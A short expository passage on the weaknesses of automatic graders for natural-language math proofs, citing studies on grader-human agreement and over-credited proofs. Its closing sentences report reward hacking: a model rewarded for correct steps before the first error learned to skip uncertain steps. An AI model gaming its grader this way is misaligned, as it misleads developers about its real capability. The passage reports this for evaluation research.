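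For proofs in ordinary language, the grader is still a weak point. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between the average scores that an automatic grader and human experts gave 14 models, but still recommends human checks on individual proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that its grader sometimes gave too much credit to proofs that only looked complete, or treated a fatal gap as a minor omission. Models can learn to exploit such weaknesses during training. When Ding and colleagues rewarded solutions for the proportion of correct steps before the first error, their model learned to skip the steps it was not confident about.
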